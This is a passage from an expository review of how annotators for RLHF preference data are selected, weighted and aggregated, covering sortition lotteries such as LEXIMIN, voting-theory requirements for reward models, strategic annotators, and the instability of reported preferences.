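Many lotteries can meet the same quotas. Older programs picked members one at a time, avoiding anyone who seemed likely to break a quota later, which gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues' method, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then looks for another panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it, and repeats until no panel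 would help. Finally, it draws one panel from the resulting lottery.

For example, a panel of two might need one graduate and one non-graduate, and one religious and one non-religious person. Six people volunteer:

- A, B and C are non-religious graduates.
- D is a religious non-graduate.
- E is a religious graduate.
- F is a non-religious non-graduate.

Only four panels meet the quotas: A and D, B and D, C and D, or E and F. An organiser who always paired D with A, B or C would meet the quotas every time, but E and F would never serve. LEXIMIN gives each of the four panels a 25 per cent chance. Everyone therefore has an inclusion probability of 25 per cent except D, who has 75 per cent because the pool contains too few people like D.

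Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with an older program on data from ten real panels. In the largest pool, organisers had to choose 110 people from 1,727 volunteers, so with equal chances each volunteer would have had a 6.4 per cent chance of selection. The older program gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03 per cent or less, while LEXIMIN gave everybody at least 2.6 per cent.

LEXIMIN can reward people for lying about themselves. If C falsely claimed to be a religious non-graduate, C's chance of selection would rise from 25 to 33 per cent. Paid annotators would have a financial reason to lie. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) attributes this weakness to the way LEXIMIN raises low probabilities without regard for high ones. An alternative that limits only the high ones often leaves many people with no chance of selection. *Maximally Random Sortition*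 (2026) instead offers a way to choose the most random lottery that meets the quotas, and discusses how much representation groups without quotas should get.

Using sortition on an existing annotator pool also skips the random invitations. Everyone in PRISM had already joined Prolific, so even a fair lottery among them would leave out people who don't do paid tasks online.

### Training a model on a panel drawn by lottery

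Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used LEXIMIN to select annotators from PRISM, with US adults as the target population. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, based on census figures and, for religion, a Pew Research Center survey. A group's share of the panel could differ from its target by up to a tenth of that target, so a group that was 20 per cent of the population could be 18 to 22 per cent of the panel. The largest panel that met these quotas had 145 people. Participants who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say" did not count towards any quota for that attribute.

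Sana and colleagues made a comparison from every pair of answers that a participant had rated differently, even when the gap was very small. They then used direct preference optimisation to train Meta's Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, none of which had any earlier chatbot training.

Sana and colleagues tested two ways of using the lottery. For the Hard Panel, they drew one panel of 145 people and trained only on those people's 5,737 comparisons. For the Soft Panel, they used all 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people, but weighted each person by their inclusion probability. In the example with six volunteers, D would count three times as much as anyone else. In both versions, making more comparisons did not give a person more influence. They also trained models on the full pool without weights and on PRISM's own US sample, in which 230 people had usable comparisons.

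The models were judged against a list of 75 principles for AI behaviour, drawn up with input from a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, or 3,000 in all. The four trained models and an untrained one answered every question. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers from best to worst, repeating this five times per question with the answers in a different order each time. The score in the table is the average number of the other four models that a model beat, so 2 is average.

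| Training data | People | Comparisons | Times training used each comparison | Score (largest model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | About 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | About 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394, weighted | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | – | 1.49 |

For the largest model, the Hard Panel version beat the full-pool version in 61.8 per cent of comparisons, and the Soft Panel version did so in 52.0 per cent. The Hard Panel version beat the one trained on PRISM's US sample in 57.6 per cent. The order was the same for the two smaller models, though the gaps were narrower. Sana and colleagues combined the rankings in six ways and got the same order each time, but this adds little confidence because all six methods used the same rankings.

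The Hard Panel's lead over the Soft Panel is hard to explain by demographics, because the two have the same training objective on average. Let L be the average training loss on one person's comparisons, π that person's inclusion probability, and k the size of the panel. The Hard Panel's objective is the sum of L over the panel's members, divided by k. Each person contributes an average of π × L to that sum across the panels that the lottery might draw. The expected objective is therefore the sum of π × L over the whole pool, divided by k, which is also the Soft Panel's objective.

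The two versions therefore aim at the same demographic mix, and the Soft Panel should come closer because it uses everyone's judgements rather than one random panel's. The proof concerns the objectives, so it doesn't guarantee that the trained models will perform equally well. But it suggests that something other than the demographic mix put the Hard Panel ahead. Sana and colleagues suggest that the Hard Panel may have done better than PRISM's US sample because LEXIMIN protects rare groups and treats similar people equally. Neither property can explain the Hard Panel's lead over the Soft Panel, because the Soft Panel's weights come from the same lottery.

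Repetition is one possible explanation. All the models received 3,538 training updates, so training used each of the Hard Panel's comparisons about 20 times and each of the full pool's only twice. Across the four training sets, the two with the most repetition had the highest scores. Sana and colleagues retrained the Hard Panel version with 2,200 updates, so that its parameters changed about as much as those of the full-pool version. Its score fell only slightly, to 2.44. This counts against the idea that the Hard Panel version just learned more, but training still used each comparison about 12 times, so repetition could still be the explanation.

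The panel's larger share of Americans may also have helped, because the yardstick reflects American views. Of the panel's 145 members, 56 (39 per cent) were in the United States, compared with roughly a fifth of PRISM's participants overall. Nationality cannot be the whole explanation, since the model trained on PRISM's US sample did worse. Most of the panel's members were outside the United States, which also weakens the claim that it represents US adults. It met the quotas partly with people from Britain and elsewhere, and a religious, married British graduate may want something different from a chatbot than an American who matches that description.

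Luck could account for much of the difference, because Sana and colleagues drew only one panel. They calculated the 95 per cent confidence interval for the Hard Panel's win rate against the full pool, 60.2 to 63.4 per cent, by resampling the judge's rankings, so it covers variation in the rankings but not variation between panels. Variation between panels could be large, since Kirk and colleagues found that different random samples of 100 PRISM participants favoured different models. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which also uses PRISM, found that the make-up of a jury of simulated annotators can substantially affect the outcome, particularly when its members disagree. A better test, which the February paper does not report, would compare many Hard Panels with many random groups of 145 people from the same pool.

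The Soft Panel is a better test of demographic correction, because it used the same people and comparisons as the full pool and repeated them equally often. Its advantage was small, at 52 wins to 48. Demographics may not explain all of that advantage, because the Soft Panel also gave busy annotators no extra influence, while the full pool counted every comparison equally. The judge also preferred the longer answer 53.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than it preferred the Soft Panel version.

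The later ICML version has a more cautious title, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, without the word "Democratic". It adds tests of other weighting functions, panel sizes and a second preference dataset, and describes the correction as "useful but dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel still performs best on PRISM, but the Soft Panel is more competitive when selecting a panel would mean discarding much better data.

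### Do people in the same group want the same thing?

Quotas and weights correct a pool only to the extent that the traits they use predict people's judgements. Kirk and colleagues tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted which of 22 topics PRISM participants raised. They found that 11 per cent of the coefficients were statistically significant, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. For instance, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Black participants talked less about climate change than white participants did.

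Background therefore somewhat influences what people ask, but this doesn't show that it predicts which answers they prefer. Participants also had a lot in common across groups. Kirk and colleagues found one cluster of people who asked whether God exists, made up of seven religious and seven non-religious people. When different people sent the same prompt, they still disagreed about the answers.

Studies of other kinds of labelling mostly find that demographics explain little. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), people judged whether tweets were sexist. Differences between the tweets accounted for about 92 per cent of the variation in their labels, and the remaining 8 per cent included both demographic effects and unexplained variation. Gender had no significant effect, but ethnicity did.

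The 92 per cent figure arises partly because some tweets are plainly sexist and others plainly aren't. A pool's make-up matters only when people disagree, so it is more useful to ask how much of the disagreement demographics explain. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that differences between individual annotators are often larger than differences between demographic groups. It also cites a 2025 study by Alipour and colleagues, in which the difficulty of the text and each annotator's general sensitivity explained more than demographics did.

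In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people to choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. They collected about 23,000 judgements, ten for each dilemma. People in both England and the United States chose the more assertive action 49 per cent of the time and the more empathetic one 42 per cent of the time. Men and women also had nearly identical averages. The largest gap between age groups was 6 points. People under 35 chose the empathetic action 47 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those aged 45 to 54.

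These averages could hide disagreement. If younger people favour empathy more than older people at work, but less within the family, the two differences may cancel out. Most participants also lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so the study provides little evidence about differences between more distant cultures.

Combinations of traits may predict judgements better than single traits. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, which found that grouping annotators by one attribute at a time did not help to predict their labels. The 2026 paper used richer combinations of attributes and found a substantial effect. Quotas on one trait at a time may therefore miss much of the influence of demographics.

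However, a detailed profile may fit only one annotator, so a model that uses it could be learning that person's habits rather than a group's. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that some earlier studies attributed better predictions to demographics without checking whether an anonymous identifier for each annotator would have worked as well. It found little association overall between annotators' backgrounds and their judgements, but notes that effects seem strongest when the content concerns the annotator's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments.

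An imbalance in a trait can bias a pool even if the trait explains little of the variation in opinion. Suppose a population has two equally large groups, and warmth appeals to 55 per cent of one and 45 per cent of the other. Group membership then explains only 1 per cent of the variation. If 70 per cent of the pool comes from the first group, the estimate of support for warmth will be 52 per cent instead of 50. That error is small, but larger than the sampling error in a very large pool. If warmth appealed to 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, membership would explain 36 per cent of the variation, and the same pool would overestimate support by 12 points. The weak link between demographics and preferences may be why the Soft Panel's weights made so little difference.

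A developer should therefore choose quotas to suit the questions. Flanigan and colleagues mention that citizens' assemblies have quotas for attributes relevant to the policy issue, as well as for traits such as age and gender. Religion is an obvious choice for prompts about abortion, while previous use of chatbots may matter more for prompts about tone. The developer could ask a trial group many background questions, find out which answers predict their judgements, and set quotas on those traits. This works only if somebody has measured the same traits in the target population. The census doesn't record how people feel about AI, so the developer would need a good survey of the public, and the people who answer such surveys are volunteers too.

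### Users, citizens or everyone affected?

A pool can represent one population well and another badly. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, for example, all-white panels seemed to suit the US sample as a whole but not its non-white members. Meng makes a similar point about data in general, which can be high-quality for one purpose and useless for another.

Users are the natural people to ask about the product itself, such as how long its answers should be. The developer has to decide whether to count every user equally or in proportion to use. In PRISM, 7 per cent of participants used language models every day, 21 per cent every week and 20 per cent every month. If weekly use means one day a week, daily users account for about two thirds of the three groups' total days of use. A pool weighted by use would therefore consist mostly of daily users. Both kinds of pool leave out people who tried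 the product, disliked it and left, though their reasons may be what the developer most wants to know.

Citizens, or adult residents, are a better target for rules that the public should have a say in. Reliable figures exist for their age, sex and education, which makes quotas and weights practical. The main drawback is that a chatbot's effects cross borders. A pool of Americans gives no say to users in India, and a developer that wants to represent both countries must decide whether to count each person or each country equally. If each person counts equally, Indians would outnumber Americans by about four to one.

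A chatbot can affect many people who never use it. If employers use one to sort job applications, it affects every applicant, and if it repeats a false stereotype about a small religious group, it affects members who have never opened it. These non-users arguably have the strongest claim to be heard, but there is no list of them to sample at random, so the developer has to guess who they are, perhaps with help from organisations that represent them.

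A developer that serves several populations could recruit a broad pool, record who made each judgement, and weight the judgements differently for different questions. Jury Learning (Gordon et al., 2022) predicts how individual annotators would label a text, then combines the predictions for a jury whose demographic make-up the developer specifies. The developer could then use the same data to form a jury of users for questions of style and a jury drawn mainly from a minority for remarks about that minority. The pool must still contain enough people from each group. For example, PRISM's participants all speak English, so reweighting their judgements can't show what people who don't speak English want.

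## How does an annotator's judgement differ from a vote?

Annotators take part at the developer's invitation rather than by right, and they compare only a few of an unlimited number of possible answers, whereas a voter chooses among all the candidates who could win. Votes also count equally, while one annotator may have fifty times as much influence as another. Voting theory still helps with combining conflicting judgements, but its guarantees weaken when the result is a score that must also apply to answers nobody has judged.

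### Elections and preference collection side by side

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares preference collection with elections as described in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences. The first five rows of the table draw on this comparison, and the others add differences in standing.

| | Election | Preference collection |
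|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed list of candidates | Endless possible prompts and answers, of which annotators see a sample |
| Participants | A fixed set of voters | Annotators, who may not represent the population |
| Each person's input | In theory, a ranking of every candidate | Comparisons between a few answers |
| Result | One or more winners | A score for any answer, including new ones |
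| Test of success | Whether the voting rule meets agreed requirements, or how well the winner serves voters | How well the scores predict judgements of new answers |
| Access | By right | By the developer's choice |
| Influence | One vote each | Usually in proportion to the number of labels |
| Privacy | Secret ballot | The developer can often trace each label |

An annotator's judgement differs from a vote mainly in how the result is used. An election can be decided without knowing why 73 of 100 voters chose the winner. Annotators' reasons matter because the reward model must also score replies in situations they never judged. If 73 of 100 annotators choose the warm reply to a panicking speaker, they may have liked its kind tone or its permission to rest, and a user who has just failed a driving test may need only one of these.

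Dai and Fleisig separate the problem of combining people's judgements from the problem of extending them to new answers. They observe that RLHF research has dealt almost exclusively with the second, which is reasonable only if annotators do not seriously disagree.

Annotators also lack voters' independence. Developers routinely coach annotators, whereas officials who coached voters until they agreed with the government would be rigging the election. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a 2020 project on summarising texts in which researchers gave labellers detailed instructions and feedback to keep them in close agreement with the researchers. Anthropic banned a few workers from its 2022 project for very poor work. Such control makes sense when annotators apply the developer's standards, but it undermines the authority model, in which their judgements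 count because they represent the public.

A secret ballot protects voters from bribes and reprisals, but annotators lack this protection if the developer can trace an unwelcome label to them. Complete secrecy, however, would stop the developer from reweighting underrepresented groups or limiting the influence of annotators who submit many judgements. Pseudonymous identifiers like PRISM's are a compromise because they link each person's judgements without revealing a name.

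### Applying a criterion or stating a wish

Voters choose the candidate they want. In RLHF, by contrast, developers often ask annotators which answer best meets a criterion, such as being helpful or unbiased, and then call the result a preference, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*.

An annotator's choice of answer isn't always a vote for how a chatbot should behave. For Anthropic's adversarial data, annotators picked the more harmful answer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives planning a bank robbery as an example of what they might ask about, and an annotator could pick the better robbery plan without wanting a chatbot that helps robbers.

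The gap between a judgement and a vote is smaller in ordinary data but does not disappear. An annotator may want chatbots to be brisk and still judge that a warm reply would help a panicking person more. If 70 per cent of annotators call a reply "more helpful", that doesn't mean 70 per cent want the chatbot to talk that way. Coyne suggests that when annotators are simply asked which output they prefer, it is easier to read their answers as decisions.

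The distinction also affects how a developer can handle disagreement. Dai and Fleisig separate preferences that a developer could satisfy separately for each user from judgements that must apply to every user. A chatbot can be warm with one person and brisk with another, but its rule about helping with robberies has to be the same for both.

### Equal labels or equal people?

Suppose three people in a pool of 40 supply 80 per cent of its 10,000 labels, or about 2,667 each. The other 37 supply about 54 each. The busy three choose the warm reply 90 per cent of the time and everyone else chooses it 40 per cent of the time. Then

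support for warmth, counting labels equally = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%

support for warmth, counting people equally = (3 × 0.9 + 37 × 0.4) / 40 = 44%.

The Bradley-Terry formula scores the warm reply 1.39 higher than the other reply if every label has equal weight, but 0.25 lower if every annotator has equal weight. The choice of weights therefore reverses the direction of training.

To count people equally, the developer divides each label's weight by the number of labels its annotator supplied. A label from one of the three busiest annotators then counts about a fiftieth as much as anyone else's. Without this correction, the pool provides no more information about the public's taste than roughly five equally active people would. But the correction increases the noise from random error in individual labels, because the result now depends mainly on the 2,000 labels from the other 37 people.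 With respect to this error, the 10,000 weighted labels are only as precise as about 2,300 unweighted ones.

Weighting annotators equally does not give them an equal say on every subject. If only one annotator judged recipes, that person alone would decide what the model learns about recipes. Equal weighting also counts someone who labelled a single pair as much as someone who worked for a month, so a developer might require a minimum number of labels.

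Anthropic gave every comparison in its 2022 data equal weight, so the workers who completed the most comparisons had the most influence. Workloads also vary in newer datasets such as Community Alignment, for which Zhang and colleagues report a median of 26 conversations per annotator and a maximum of 249. Theoretical models often leave out this imbalance. The model in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), for example, assumes that every annotator is equally likely to be drawn for each comparison.

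Unequal workloads bias the result only if busy annotators judge differently from the rest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculates one of its measures with and without weighting annotators by how many judgements they made, and the two versions differ by less than a point in each category. A developer that records who made each judgement can easily run the same check.

### The case for treating annotation as voting

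Conitzer and colleagues argue that a developer who trains one model on conflicting judgements is already combining them, even if nobody chose the method. Using social choice theory at least makes the method explicit. They expect deliberate aggregation to be fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect it to answer factual questions more accurately, since a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

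One of their proposals is to have a jury rank the answers to each prompt, combine the rankings by a stated voting rule, and train the reward model on the collective ranking. This would reveal disagreement that a single label hides, but a jury of ten needs ten times as many judgements per prompt as a single annotator.

Another proposal, similar to Jury Learning, combines predicted ratings for a simulated group that matches everyone the system affects. This needs fewer judgements, but it relies on characteristics that predict people's ratings well, which demographic traits often do not.

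The argument is a good reason to use the mathematics of voting, but it does not establish what annotators are entitled to. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether democratic norms should apply to annotation. They note that a developer might reasonably give more weight to experienced evaluators, which would violate the usual requirement that swapping two voters' ballots leaves the result unchanged.

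### Unanimity and the majority's favourite

Dai and Fleisig rewrite several voting requirements for reward models. They describe each answer a by a list of numbers and each person's tastes by a matching list θ, so that the person's score for the answer is θ · a (multiply the matching entries and add up). Write f(a) for the score that the trained reward model gives, and ε for a margin too small to matter. Unanimity then requires

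if θ · a − θ · b > ε for everyone in the population, then f(a) − f(b) > ε.

The condition covers people who never annotated and answers that no annotator saw, so nobody can check it directly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found diverging preferences in about 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair. Even when all four annotators agree, their agreement proves little about the rest of the population. If a fifth of the public disagreed with the majority, four randomly chosen annotators would still all side with the majority 41 per cent of the time.

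A reward model can violate unanimity even for answers that everyone has judged. Suppose every annotator ranks a thorough answer of 1,000 words first, a correct one of 100 words second and a wrong one of 200 words last. If the reward model can take only length into account, it must always favour either longer answers or shorter ones. Favouring longer answers fits two of the three comparisons, and those two have by far the largest differences in length. The best-fitting scores therefore put the wrong answer about 0.4 ahead of the short correct one, which implies that 60 per cent of annotators prefer the wrong answer, although none of them do.

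The problem can also arise in models that take in more than length, as real reward models do. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof by Ge and colleagues that unanimity can fail whenever the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to richer models. A reward model is useful because it scores every answer with one set of parameters, but this is also why unanimity can fail, since fitting some comparisons better can mean fitting others worse.

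Another familiar requirement is to choose the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Dai and Fleisig's version compares options by the population's average score instead. If 60 people score A one point above B and 40 score B five points above A, A wins the majority vote, but B's average score is 1.4 points higher.

The way a developer prepares the labels can also decide whether the majority's favourite wins. Suppose 51 people rank A above B above C, and 49 rank B above C above A. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, but if annotators compare every pair equally often, B wins 74.5 per cent of its comparisons and A only 51 per cent. With a reward model that can give each answer any score, Bradley-Terry training then ranks the answers by their average share of wins, as the Borda count does, so B comes first. If the developer reduces each pair to the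 majority's choice before training, A comes first. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this, treating the minority's labels as noise.

Sometimes every option loses to another in a majority vote. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options. Majorities prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. No set of scores can match all three results, so the training method has to override one of the majorities. Three well-known voting rules produce three different winners in this example.

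### Can annotators vote strategically?

Strategic voting means misreporting one's preferences to get a better result. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating an answer out of 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the other two think it deserves a 6. If the developer takes the average, honest ratings give 5, but the first person can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6 either way, so the first person gains nothing by exaggerating. An annotator who only compares answers can still exaggerate. Someone who would honestly pick the warm reply 60 per cent of the time can pick it every time.

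Dai and Fleisig consider strategic behaviour less pressing for preference data, because there are so many possible answers and the outcome is a set of scores rather than one winner. They add that even in simple two-way classification, Hardt and colleagues found that around 10 per cent of evaluators would have to coordinate to change a trained model substantially.

This is reassuring for a pool of thousands with even workloads, since 10 per cent of Community Alignment's annotators would be about 360 people, but in a pool of 40 it would be only four. If the threshold applies to the share of labels, any one of the busy three in the earlier example exceeds it alone. In Anthropic's 2022 pool, three of the busiest 20 would together have supplied about 12 per cent of the data. Anthropic had invited its selected workers to a shared Slack channel, so they could have coordinated without much difficulty,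 though nothing suggests that they did.

The large number of possible answers is also weaker protection against manipulation than it seems. A group that wanted a chatbot to favour one political party would not need to know which prompts will matter. Its members could choose the friendlier answer whenever the party came up, and the reward model would extend the pattern to new prompts. If all annotators would honestly choose the friendlier answer 47 per cent of the time, but a tenth of them always chose it, its share would rise to 52 per cent.

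*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a method estimates each annotator's tastes separately, one strategic annotator can do serious damage in the worst case. In the paper's example, an annotator who disagrees with everyone else pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, which moves the model away from what the others want. The paper also proves that, with k annotators, any method that prevents manipulation completely, by never rewarding misreporting, can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction.

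One proposed remedy for misreporting takes the median of the annotators' estimated preferences and makes cautious assumptions where data is thin. Under further assumptions, it nearly removes the incentive to misreport and approaches the best possible model as the data grows. It needs many annotators and many judgements from each, because one label isn't enough to estimate a person's preferences.

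These are worst cases, and the manipulator must know a lot about the method and the other annotators. Few hired annotators gain much from changing the model, which is a better reason to expect little strategic answering from them than the number of answers is. Volunteers with a cause might answer more strategically, especially online, where one person may be able to open several accounts.

### How much do annotators decide for themselves?

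Written principles often do not determine which answer is better. If a user has a headache, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" fits a principle of referring people to experts. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the room this leaves to annotators alignment discretion. They sort pairs of answers into three kinds:

- consensus, where at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other;
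- conflict, where principles favour different answers;
- indifference, where no principle favours either.

They measure arbitrariness as the share of consensus pairs in which the annotator chose the answer that the principles opposed. When principles conflict, they count how often the annotator sided with each principle against each other one. They convert these counts into a priority for each principle, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. The discrepancy between two annotators is the share of pairs of principles that the annotators rank in opposite orders.

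Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles from a public input exercise to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label which answer each principle favoured. Principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. When the principles agreed, annotators chose the other answer in 28.9 per cent of pairs in Anthropic's data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure was 14.4 per cent for overall preference, 14.0 for safety and 20.0 for helpfulness.

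When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, annotators tended to prioritise rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and to give less weight to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, though no principle took priority every time. Buyl and colleagues treated all the people behind each dataset as a single annotator, so their results can't show whether different groups use their discretion differently.

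"Arbitrary" is a harsh word for these choices, because neither dataset came with a complete list of guiding principles and Anthropic had told its workers to rely largely on their own intuitions. The figures also depend on GPT-4o's reading of each principle. When GPT-4o acted as an annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1 per cent of the time, because the consensus was based on its own readings. In Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus in 9.3 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6 per cent, both well below the human figure. People may have been more careless than the models, or the models may share a reading of the principles that many people reject. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) instead describes such choices as misreading or ignoring the text, and concludes that the principles enforced in practice can differ significantly from the written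 ones.

Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to judges, who also have to weigh general principles against one another. A voter can ignore every principle in a party's manifesto and doesn't have to explain the vote. But a judge normally gives reasons that a higher court can review, whereas a preference label records only the choice. Buyl and colleagues want datasets to include annotators' reasons as well. This would help a developer check whether annotators had applied its criteria, but if the aim is only to learn which answer people want, a poor explanation is not a reason to discard the choice.

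## Do annotators hold the preferences they report?

People often pick an answer to a question they have never thought about, and they may pick differently next time. A preference dataset records that pick in the same way as a firm conviction. The most detailed study of this problem in AI training data probably overstates how common it is, but wording and presentation seem to sway some judgements. Removing inconsistent annotators is risky because they may hold different views from those who remain.

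### Answers without opinions

Surveys asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and many people changed sides between interviews. Converse (1964) argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* that most of them had not changed their minds. Answers four years apart differed about as much as answers two years apart, whereas they would have differed more if opinions had drifted gradually. Answers on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business fitted a model in which a minority held a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random. Converse later called such answers non-attitudes. People without an opinion may still answer because they want to be helpful or don't want to seem ignorant.

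Even when interviews are only a few months apart, typically only about half of respondents give the same answer to a political question both times. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, replied to Converse in 1975 that vague questions could make people's answers unstable even if they did have opinions. Annotators' answers may be unstable for the same reason, since their instructions often use words as vague as "helpful".

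Psychologists found that people also construct preferences while answering, from whatever comes to mind. They judge a treatment differently if told that 90 per cent of patients survive than if told that 10 per cent die. They may choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. The political scientist John Zaller similarly described a survey answer as a sample of the considerations in a person's head. He later wrote that this model remained sound but understated the force of opinions that people may struggle to express in a survey. An unstable answer therefore does not prove that someone has no opinion.

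### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for unstable answers in two datasets. In PRISM, participants rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They counted two prompts as similar if this value was above 0.9 in PRISM or above 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no prompt appears twice. They called a similar pair inconsistent if one person's scores for the two prompts differed by at least 15 points, a threshold they chose because it is roughly one standard deviation of such differences.

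By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent. Neither figure measures how often people contradict themselves. PRISM participants rated several answers to the same prompt, and only 65 of the 136 pairs had both the same prompt and the same answer. In the others, the person may have liked one answer better. With the same thresholds, the rate in a much larger set of PRISM pairs, reported in an appendix, was 54.9 per cent, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

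The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, Ghafouri and colleagues judged that one prompt was more harmful than the other, for example because it asked about pupils' personal details and not only how a school records grades. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results were differences in the expected direction on these four pairs. Their stricter count includes only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction. That leaves 78 cases, or 11.6 per cent.

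In the most striking case, one annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average across about 90 annotators fell from 80 for the first request to 65 for the second. Ghafouri and colleagues considered the requests equivalent, but the first mentioned ignoring alarms and the second mentioned maximising power output, which may sound more like ordinary engineering. Annotators were much steadier on two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, which both averaged 6.

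### One greeting, three scores

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM pairs in which the same person had scored the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. This left 44 pairs, whose two scores differed by 15 to 90 points. They classified each pair based on the kind of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference in that case.

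| Classification | Pairs | Typical sign | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | No plausible basis for a preference | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | Several reasonable ways to judge the answer | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
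| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Contested values and moderate scores | Agreement with a statement about insurrection, rated 63 and 85 |

The researchers acknowledge that these labels are interpretations. All 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes. This is weak evidence that the categories are right, because the researchers had already reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting.

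The repeats may also be weaker evidence than they seem. The three scores for the greeting form three pairs, so one person may account for three of the 44. After the opening message, PRISM showed two answers from the same model together, so annotators may have seen some repeats at the same time. Four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which some annotators may have given by leaving the slider in the middle.

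The 44 pairs also can't show how much a typical annotator wavers, because Ghafouri and colleagues included only gaps of at least 15 points. Kirk and colleagues had searched PRISM for all cases where one participant scored identical answers to the same prompt, whatever the gap. They also found 44, by coincidence, with an average gap of 5.8 points and a median of 1. When different people scored the same answer to the same prompt, the average gap was 35.4 points. Much of the disagreement in PRISM therefore seems to be between people, although participants who saw two identical answers together could easily score them alike.

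Annotators were less consistent in other retests. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. Random choices would have matched at most 50 per cent of the time. They chose the same answer again 74 per cent of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better".

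Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years. Of these, 92 per cent agreed that what they had written about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. But when they rated and ranked four chatbots in the same session, the chatbot they rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 69 per cent of the time. People may have stable general preferences but judge particular conversations inconsistently.

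Ratings also depend on whether annotators read or hear an answer. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), new annotators who read PRISM answers gave them about the same average score as the original participants had, while those who heard the answers scored them about 7 points higher.

### Are inconsistent annotators more permissive?

If unstable answers were spread evenly across opinions, they would blur the result without favouring a side. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that in PluriHarms they favour leniency. To measure each annotator's consistency, they grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated

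inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings.

The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65.

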